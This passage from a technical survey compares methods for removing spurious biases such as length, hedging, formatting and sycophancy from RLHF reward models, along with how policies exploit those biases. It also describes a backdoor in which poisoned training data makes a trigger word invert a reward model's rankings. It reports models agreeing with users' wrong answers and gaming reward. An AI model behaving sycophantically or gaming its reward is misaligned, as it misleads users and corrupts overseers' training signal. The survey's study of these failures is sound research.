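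The sycophancy test uses factual questions in which the user suggests an answer, which may be right or wrong. In training, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers when the user was right, and to 20% of the rejected answers when the user was wrong. In the test data, they varied the first percentage from 10% to 80% and set the second so that the two added up to 100%. When the first percentage is low, the phrase appears mostly in wrong answers.

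The main measure compares each reward model with an oracle, which is the same kind of model trained on data without the phrase. CARD's accuracy stayed within 0.05 of the oracle's at every setting, while the accuracy of ordinary training differed from the oracle's by more than 0.15 at some. The table gives the lowest accuracy over all settings for this test and for one on concept bias.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
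|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the concept test, the reward model judges whether a label of "positive" or "negative" fits a shoe review. All positive training reviews mention colour and all negative ones mention size, but this link is weaker or reversed in the test data. With ordinary training, the model learned this link so thoroughly that its worst accuracy was far below chance.

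In both tests, the surrogate directly identifies the bias, and the test data contain the same bias that training targeted, at a different strength. The theorem's assumptions don't hold in the sycophancy data either. If the user is right on half of the questions, the phrase appears in 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Correctness is therefore statistically dependent on the surrogate, and making the representation fully independent of the surrogate would remove information about correctness. CARD's result supports the training procedure, but the theorem can't explain it.

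In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward model that used both the bias-free and spurious parts of the code had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for ordinary training, so most of the improvement did not depend on separating the two parts. The separation mattered more for a direct measure of concept bias, which fell from 0.42 with the full code to 0.15 with $\hat Z_C$ alone.

These experiments are small and use old models, BERT from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. The ordinary baseline is a small network on top of BERT's representations. CARD's worst-case accuracy is only 11 to 14 points above that of random scores. The experiments don't show whether an autoencoder could compress long answers from modern models without losing the single wrong word or line of code that decides a comparison.

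### DIR's penalty on a named bias

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no separate code. It uses the representation that already feeds the score and penalises its mutual information with a named bias $b$. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{prediction};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\,\mathrm{MI}(\text{prediction};\, b),$$

where the prediction is the reward model's preference between the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. Maximising a lower bound on the term before the minus sign gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the other term, Li and colleagues rely on the fact that processing can't create information. The prediction is computed from the two answers' representations, so it can't contain more information about the bias than they do.

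For length, $b$ records only whether the chosen answer is the longer one. A small classifier, $q$, predicts it from the difference between the answers' representations, $u = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

$$\frac1B\sum_i \log q(b_i\mid u_i) \;-\; \frac1{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\log q(b_j\mid u_i).$$

The penalty compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own bias label with how well it predicts labels taken from the whole batch. The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would reward information about the bias, contrary to the paper's stated aim. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence. The penalty is then about 0.42, which is an upper bound on the true mutual information, 0.19. If the classifier can only guess, both are zero.

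Each training step first improves the classifier, then updates the reward model on the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. CausalRM also trains against an adversarial head, but DIR's classifier predicts the bias instead of the preference, and it reads the representation that the score uses. A predictive spurious feature therefore can't stay in that representation without being penalised, provided the developer has named it. As with CARD, the penalty also applies to any real quality that correlates with the bias.

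Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, so most of it remained. The chosen answers in these data are shorter on average (623 tokens against 707), so the preference for long answers can't come from a simple bias towards length in the labels.

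The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in per cent.

| DIR setting | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 69.4 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty shrank the gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 10 and barely changed accuracy on Normal, as one would expect if the reward model relied less on style. But it also significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, so Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. At that setting, their method was as accurate on Hard as ALBM, an earlier method for length bias.

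PPO with the DIR reward model raised a Llama policy's average over nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%. Using an openly available Skywork reward model instead gave 63.3%. The DIR-trained policy's answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. Training the DIR reward model took 67 minutes instead of 50.

### DIR on phrases, formats and two biases at once

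In one sycophancy experiment, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs, and 70% of the time that was the chosen answer. Ordinary training reached 86.4% accuracy on clean test pairs, but only 79.7% when every rejected test answer contained the phrase. DIR scored 87.2% and 86.2% on the same two tests. InfoRM, which gets no information about the phrase, scored 86.4% and 84.0%, so it achieved most of DIR's gain over ordinary training on the harder test.

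DIR looks less effective in the runs where the phrase usually marked the rejected answer. A reward model that ignored the phrase should do equally well with and without it. DIR scored about 4 to 6.5 points higher when the phrase was on the rejected answers, so it still penalised the phrase. Some of that penalty could be legitimate, since an irrelevant "Yes, you are right." does make an answer slightly worse.

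The format experiment started from 71,600 pairs and added pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat the same content without that formatting. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. Ordinary training still produced a reward model that preferred the bold version in 89.0% of tests and the list version in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no preference.

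Removing the planted pairs worked just as well on format, with 49.0% and 52.5%, but it lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories by 4 to 8 points. This is odd because the planted pairs contained no information about quality. Either the filter also removed useful pairs, or the results vary a lot between runs. DIR beat ordinary training in three of the four categories and scored about 5 points lower in the fourth.

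Li and colleagues also trained against length and the planted phrase together, with a classifier for each. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, ordinary training scored 82.6% on the phrase test. Targeting the phrase alone raised this to 88.6%, but targeting both biases raised it to only 84.4%. Targeting both lowered the correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.445, while targeting length alone lowered it to 0.424. The model trained against both still had the best overall RM-Bench accuracy of the three models compared, at 70.0%. A developer can add a penalty for each known bias, but each penalty may weaken the others.

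In all of these experiments, the developer names the bias and labels it in every pair, and the test measures that same bias. RM-Bench is the closest to a new test, because its answers come from a different source than the training pairs.

### Invariance to several shortcuts, and to a change of domain

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, target several spurious features in one loss. Their method is called PRISM but has nothing to do with the dataset of that name. The theory treats a change such as lengthening an answer as an element of a mathematical group, so every change must have an exact inverse. This is an idealisation for edits to text, and the training loss itself is simpler:

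$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the two answers are in the named features, from near 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical ones. A developer can measure these features with a simple rule, such as a word count, or with a language model as judge. $R$ is the sum, over all the features, of the squared correlation between each feature and the rewards in a batch.

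If the features are fixed, $K$ changes only how much each pair counts. At a reward gap of 1 with $\lambda_1 = 1$, the factor in front of the gradient is 0.50 for two answers with identical features and 0.27 for two with very different features. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that differ in something other than the named features, much as NormBT focuses on pairs that are close in the model's representation. Like ODIN's penalty, the term $R$ is limited to detecting linear relationships.

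Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on several out-of-distribution preference datasets and less reliance on shortcuts in the resulting policies. These datasets are a broader test than a planted phrase, but higher accuracy on them doesn't show that the method removed biases the developer didn't list.

DIAL uses unlabelled data instead of a list of biases, so the developer doesn't have to name the spurious features. It trains on preference pairs from a source domain and aligns their representations with those of unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the reward model will be used. A feature that is common in one domain and rare in the other makes the representations easy to tell apart, so alignment discourages the model from encoding it. However, the developer has to know the target domain in advance, and a test on that domain only measures robustness to the shift the model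 was trained for.

Alignment can miss a spurious feature that is equally common in both domains. If long answers make up half of each domain but are usually better in one and worse in the other, the length distributions already match, and the reward model can keep its length bias. Alignment can also do harm when the domains differ in quality. If most source answers are good and most target answers are poor, forcing their representations to match could make some poor answers look good.

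## Training on everything and removing the bias afterwards

The methods so far all intervene during the reward model's training. A developer can instead run full-gradient training on every pair and then edit the finished model to remove biases. Editing needs no second training run, and it works on reward models that others have released. If it removed biases as effectively as selective training does, there would be little reason to postpone, reweight or rewrite pairs.

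### Projecting out a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use one of the simplest possible edits. They collect answers that have a feature, such as verbosity, and matching answers that lack it. For each answer they take $h$, the final-layer representation that feeds the score. They average each group, subtract one mean from the other and scale the result to length 1:

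$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\|\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\|}.$$

This vector is called a probe. The edit then removes the part of every representation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$, which is called null-space projection. When the score is $w^\top h + b$, projecting $h$ is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - \alpha\,(p^\top w)\,p$, so the whole correction amounts to changing the last layer's weights.

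Suppose representations have two dimensions and $w = (2, 1)$. Concise correct answers average $(1, 1)$ and verbose correct ones $(4, 5)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Since $p^\top w = 2$, the projection changes $w$ to $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$.

| Answer | Representation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.2 |
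| Correct, verbose | (4, 5) | 13 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, concise | (0, 2) | 2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong, verbose | (3, 6) | 12 | −1.2 |

Before the edit, the verbose wrong answer scores 9 points higher than the concise correct one. After it, verbosity doesn't affect the score, and correct answers score 1.4 points higher than wrong ones.

The projection also removes the part of any other quality that lies along $p$. If clearer writing moves a representation by $(1, 0)$, it adds 2 points to the reward before the edit and 0.8 after it. The edit would remove all of the effect of a quality parallel to $p$ and none of the effect of one perpendicular to it.

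### Biases in five released reward models

Fein and colleagues applied this to five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which came out of the large curation effort described earlier. The other two are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model released with RewardBench 2 and a DeBERTa model from 2023.

For length, they had Llama 3.1 8B write correct and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the projection.

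| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |

DeBERTa favours long answers. It can't distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is longer. The developers of the four newer models curated the training data partly to remove this preference, and these models now have the opposite bias, often scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Some of the expanded solutions may contain new errors, which would justify part of the drop in accuracy, but the projection recovers most of the drop in three of the four models.

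The newer models don't always give longer answers lower scores. On RewardBench 2, scores from the Llama model released with that benchmark rise with length (rank correlation 0.37), and the projection raises the correlation to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as undoing the overcorrection. The increase is an improvement only if longer answers in that benchmark deserved higher scores than they were getting, which a correlation can't establish.

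Hedging had a larger effect. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. After the projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

That figure does not show that the edit also removed much of a justified preference for directness. An ideal reward model would rank a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. On GSM8K questions that it could answer, the Skywork Llama model preferred the direct correct answer 100% of the time before the edit and only 60% after it. On questions that it got wrong, the rate fell from 100% to 51%. The edited model's preference for directness therefore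 does depend on its own accuracy, but only weakly.

The right strength also varies between models. In a related test, the team appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the level a reward model scored highest tracked whether it could answer the question. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full projection, the standard edit, raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork Llama 8B, full projection lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

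All five models also scored answers differently depending on where the correct option appeared in a list. The projection helped DeBERTa most, reducing the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on multiple-choice GSM8K questions. For Skywork Llama 8B, the standard deviation rose from 7.6 to 7.7.

### How far the correction carries

The length probe came from mathematics problems alone, so Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to test whether applying it lowers accuracy on other prompts. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They report that this is non-inferior to the original with a margin of 5 points, meaning they could statistically reject a loss of 5 points or more.

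That margin allows a large loss of accuracy. Skywork Llama 8B gets 10.6% wrong, so a drop of just under 5 points would increase its errors by almost half. The team chose the margin because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit could take a model from first place to fifth and still pass. The measured losses were well within the margin. For the four newer models, the length projection changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.1 points. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, but its original accuracy of 26.4% was barely above guessing.

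Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. Projecting out hedging reduced one Skywork model's average gap on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2. PPO's penalty on drift would then count about four times as much relative to the reward, unless the developer rescaled the scores.

The test closest to actual use is best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K. A small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and each reward model picked one. The average absolute correlation between length and score among the 64 solutions fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

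Nearly all of this change comes from DeBERTa, whose correlation fell from 0.297 to −0.005 and whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models started with correlations between −0.03 and 0.03, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The test used probes from other GSM8K questions answered by the same small model, so it covers new questions but not a new kind of answer.

For chat prompts from AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new length probes instead of reusing the mathematical one. For four models, the answers chosen after the edit beat those chosen before it in 51 to 54% of length-controlled comparisons. For the Llama model released with RewardBench 2, which had improved the most on verbose mathematics solutions, they won only 46%.

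### Why agreement and model style are harder

A projection works well if the feature lies along a single direction in the representation and nothing valuable shares that direction. To test the first condition, the team trained a linear classifier to recognise each feature from $h$, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. They scored each classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

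Removing one direction reduced the AUC for length in the RewardBench 2 Llama model from 0.996 to 0.509, and the AUC for hedging in Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.931 to 0.561. In each case, a single direction held nearly all the linear information about the feature. The smallest Skywork model still had an AUC of 0.770 for length after one direction was removed, so it must represent length along several directions.

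Sycophancy fails the second condition. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and found that reward models that otherwise picked the right answer favoured the user's wrong one in 24 to 63% of cases. The classifier for telling agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. Both kinds of agreement lie along much the same direction, so removing it affects both. On BigBench questions, the projection cut Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut agreement with right suggestions, on questions the model got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the projection made the RewardBench 2 Llama model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion (75.6% to 88.7%) and far less likely to accept a right one (96.3% to 27.6%).

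Part of this trade-off comes from how it is measured. A reward model that ignored users' suggestions completely would never switch from a right answer because of a bad suggestion, but it would also never correct a wrong one because of a good suggestion. Whether losing those corrections counts as damage depends on whether a reward model should treat the user's opinion as evidence, but the rise in harmful agreement is a failure either way.

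The evidence on model style is weaker. For each of ten language models, the team measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Answer quality could explain some of this, if Qwen2.5 assigns high probability to good answers.

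Fein and colleagues class style as resistant to a linear fix because it arises from many sources that depend on the prompt. Their own classifier results don't clearly support this. After one removal, the AUC for style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, about as far as it did for hedging. They don't report how projecting out style affects rewards, so it is still unclear whether a linear edit would work.

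### Editing neurons and sparse features

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which acts on individual neurons throughout the network, whereas projection acts on the final representation. CIRM uses counts of five features in each answer: characters, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each count, positively or negatively, and fixes those activations at their median values from 500 RewardBench examples. Those neurons then have the same values for both answers in a pair, so they can no longer contribute to the reward gap. CIRM changes fewer than 2% of neurons.

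The table compares its RM-Bench accuracy, in per cent, with that of two corrections that use only length. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
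| GRM 2B | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM 2B | Regression on length | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM 2B | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Relying less on style should lower Easy accuracy. CIRM hardly lowers it, which Shinoda and colleagues count as an advantage, but Hard accuracy is also almost unchanged, so the simplest explanation is that CIRM removed little of the bias. The regression overcorrected FsfairX, whose Hard accuracy ended 20 points above its Easy accuracy. On GRM, it narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 41 points to under 3 without retraining.

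CIRM did better when the team used the reward models to label data for DPO. With GRM's labels, a Llama 3 8B policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, and its raw win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1%. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but cut the raw rate to 40.2%. CIRM's policy wrote answers as long as before, so shorter answers don't explain its improvement.

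Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so suppressing one to remove a bias can affect the others too. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is more likely to represent only one thing. SteerRM, which suppresses the features that represent formatting, gained far more on RM-Bench Hard than CIRM did, though on a different reward model.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse features to a broader fault. A reward model is unstable on a pair if it ranks the answers correctly but reverses its ranking after a change that preserves their meaning. The paper produces such reversals in three ways:

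- Paraphrase: GPT-4o replaces the words to which the score is most sensitive, repeating until the ranking flips.
- Added phrases: the better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
- Backdoor: someone has poisoned the training data so that a trigger word in the prompt inverts the ranking.

It is questionable whether the added phrases preserve meaning, since a false warning makes an answer worse. To repair the model, feature steering finds the sparse features whose average activation rises most under the perturbation and switches them off or reverses them. A second method, residual correction, learns an adjustment that varies with the input. The paper reports that both methods substantially reduce wrong preferences on harmlessness and hallucination benchmarks while preserving performance on unperturbed answers.

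Steering, unlike a projection, subtracts a feature only to the extent that it is active in an answer. The developer still needs examples with and without the perturbation to find the features, so the repair might not stop a paraphrase attack that works through other features.

### BiasReducer against retraining

None of these comparisons includes a reward model retrained to remove the same bias, but the one in *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does. Its method edits only the final weights $w$, as null-space projection effectively does, but adapts the edits to each dataset.

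BiasReducer first trains an encoder, modelled on a sparse autoencoder, to track seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute $a$, it computes $C_a$, the covariance between the representation and the encoder's reading of that attribute. The edited weights are

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a .$$

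If $C_a$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the toy model's weights become $(0.8, -0.6)$, as before. The strength $\lambda$ ranges from 0.125 to 2. BiasReducer picks the value that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out pairs from the Skywork dataset by at most 2 points. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the reward and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This ranking uses the new answers but not their preference labels.

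The retrained baseline adapts RRM, which labels answers from other prompts as ties, by fine-tuning the released reward models further on RRM's data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five reward models. The middle column shows results for a single edit chosen on the Skywork data and used for every benchmark. Neither RRM nor that edit uses the benchmark answers.

| Benchmark | Original | Single fixed edit | RRM | BiasReducer |
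|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 42.9 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer has the highest average on all three benchmarks, although RRM beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The fixed edit is a fairer comparison with RRM, and it scores higher than RRM on two benchmarks and lower on the third. RRM might also do better when used to train a model from scratch than when used to repair a finished one.

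The benchmarks favour strong edits. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. RM-Bench Hard favours plain answers in the same way, and the team doesn't report Easy or Normal accuracy. For one 8-billion-parameter model, skipping the accuracy check and using $\lambda = 1$ raised the gain on Hard from 9.2 points to 22.8. The 2-point limit on the Skywork data may not prevent overcorrection towards brevity, because in the Skywork pairs that Li and colleagues used, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

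The team also trained two policies with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained each policy once with the original Mistral 7B reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
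| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in length without lowering quality. The sycophancy figures are based on only a few answers, 8 against 4 for Qwen. They are consistent with the earlier finding that agreement is hard to fix linearly, because the judge counted only unwarranted agreement and nobody measured whether the policies also stopped agreeing with users who were right. No policy was trained with an RRM reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing or retraining produces the better policy.

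### Whether an edit can replace selective training

These results give developers little reason to retrain a reward model to remove a bias that they can name and that lies along one direction. A penalty of 0.001 points per character raised FsfairX's score on RM-Bench Hard by 9.7 points with almost no computation, and also raised its overall accuracy. That gain is about two-thirds of what patterning achieved with far more computation, though on a different reward model. Nobody has yet compared an edit with patterning, tie training or selection by prompt-free gap on the same reward model.

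Editing a trained reward model can't add a judgement that the model never learned. After an edit removed its preference for length, DeBERTa ranked fewer than half of the mathematics pairs correctly, because it had learned little else it could use to rank them. Selective training could in principle have taught the same model something about correctness, since when length can't explain a pair's label, the model has to learn another feature to fit it. Removing a direction from a finished model is unlikely to produce the kind of gains on reasoning that Mao and colleagues reported.

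The Skywork models suggest that curation and editing are both useful. Curation made the models much better than DeBERTa at judging content but introduced a bias against long solutions, and a projection then removed much of that bias in two of the three. An alternative to editing would matter most for sycophancy, but the data-based methods that Blank and colleagues tried did not solve it either.

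## What happens when a policy is optimised against a corrected reward

Developers usually measure a reward model's bias on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers, and check that a correction reduces it there. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes its own answers, which make up the policy-induced distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correction can succeed on the audit distribution while the policy replaces one bias with another.

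### Subtracting one feature

The theory covers a policy trained to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference policy, the model it started as. For a reward $r$, the best such policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training therefore makes high-scoring answers more probable, and a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect.

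To correct the reward, a developer lists some features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and stated confidence, and regresses the reward on them over the audit distribution. If $g_i$ is the coefficient of the unwanted feature, the corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Repeating the regression on $r'$ gives a coefficient of exactly zero for the targeted feature and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so an audit of the targeted feature always passes.

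Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. In the reference policy's answers, both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers tend to hedge more. Multiplying a normal density by $\exp(v^\top y/\beta)$ moves its mean by $\Sigma v/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $v$ the list of reward weights. With $\beta = 1$, optimisation before the correction shifts the two features by

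$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the length weight to zero changes the shifts to −0.25 for length and +0.5 for confidence. Confidence now rises, even though its weight is still 0.5, because the reward for length had been lowering confidence by 0.5 and cancelling the effect of that weight.

### Five outcomes

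Lamparth and colleagues judge whether the correction helped by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward. They check whether true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

In the example, let true reward equal a third feature, quality, which the reward model also gives a weight of 1. In the reference policy's answers, quality may correlate with length but not with confidence. The correction then subtracts the correlation of length with confidence from average confidence, and the correlation of length with quality from average quality.

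| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Substitution also includes cases where another spurious feature changes but true reward stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues call these cases neutral, and they call substitution harmful when true reward falls.

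This taxonomy counts a change in either direction, which makes success hard to achieve. If the reward model in the example gave confidence no weight, removing the length weight would raise average confidence from −0.5 to 0. This would only return the policy to its original confidence, but the taxonomy would count it as a shift to another bias. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, the correction would lower confidence from 1 to 0.5. Both biases would shrink, but the taxonomy would still count the outcome as a contaminated success at best.

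The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward contains a squared length term, so the fitted length coefficient depends on how long the audit answers are. With an average audit length of 0, the coefficient is 1.0, and subtracting the fitted length term lowers true reward by 0.10. With an average of −1.5, the coefficient is −1.4, so the correction adds reward for length, and true reward rises by 0.14.

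### What an audit cannot distinguish

The first four rows of the table differ only in the reference policy. Suppose the audit uses answers from another source, in which length, confidence and quality are independent. Then the joint distribution of the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the features on the audit is the same in all four cases. So is any score computed from that distribution, including ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and correlation with true reward.

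Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove their impossibility theorem. For any fixed $\beta$, there are four reference policies for which no audit score can tell success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even with access to the true reward. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's answers. The proof cuts off the normal distributions at a large value to satisfy this.
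- On the audit distribution, no feature is a linear combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the prompt and the other features stay fixed.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for its reward and $\beta$.

Audit scores can fail to identify the outcome because it depends on the reference policy, and these audits contain no information about that policy. The scores may still help predict the outcome. This result assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows $\beta$, reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives an estimate of what the optimised policy will do. This works only for mild optimisation. In the two-feature example, 10,000 audit answers are equivalent to about 4,700 draws from the optimised policy at $\beta = 1$, but less than one draw at $\beta = 0.25$.

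Even when the reference policy is fixed, ranking accuracy does not reflect changes in the scale of the scores, such as the one that followed the projection of hedging. In the two-feature example, the correction lowers the standard deviation of the scores from 0.87 to 0.5. If the training code rescales the corrected reward to its original standard deviation, the shift in confidence grows from 0.5 to 0.87. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

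Under the sufficiency theorem, a developer can identify the right outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under both optimised policies. The theorem assumes that the conditions of the impossibility result hold for both the original and the corrected reward, and it requires a correct list of spurious features. It nearly restates the definitions, since these averages define the outcomes.

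Nobody has the true reward for new answers, so developers have to use human judges, language-model judges or questions with known answers. The averages also have sampling error and can miss changes that don't affect the mean, such as a policy becoming overconfident on half the questions and underconfident on the rest. Even if the averages show no problem, that result applies only to the listed features.

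If true reward falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the optimisation with only part of the feature's contribution removed. If any partial correction helps, the full correction removed too much. If none helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real policy by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained each version with four seeds, with 600 steps per run.

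They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which have short factual answers. Each TriviaQA response also included a probability that the answer was right. The AUC measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
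| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

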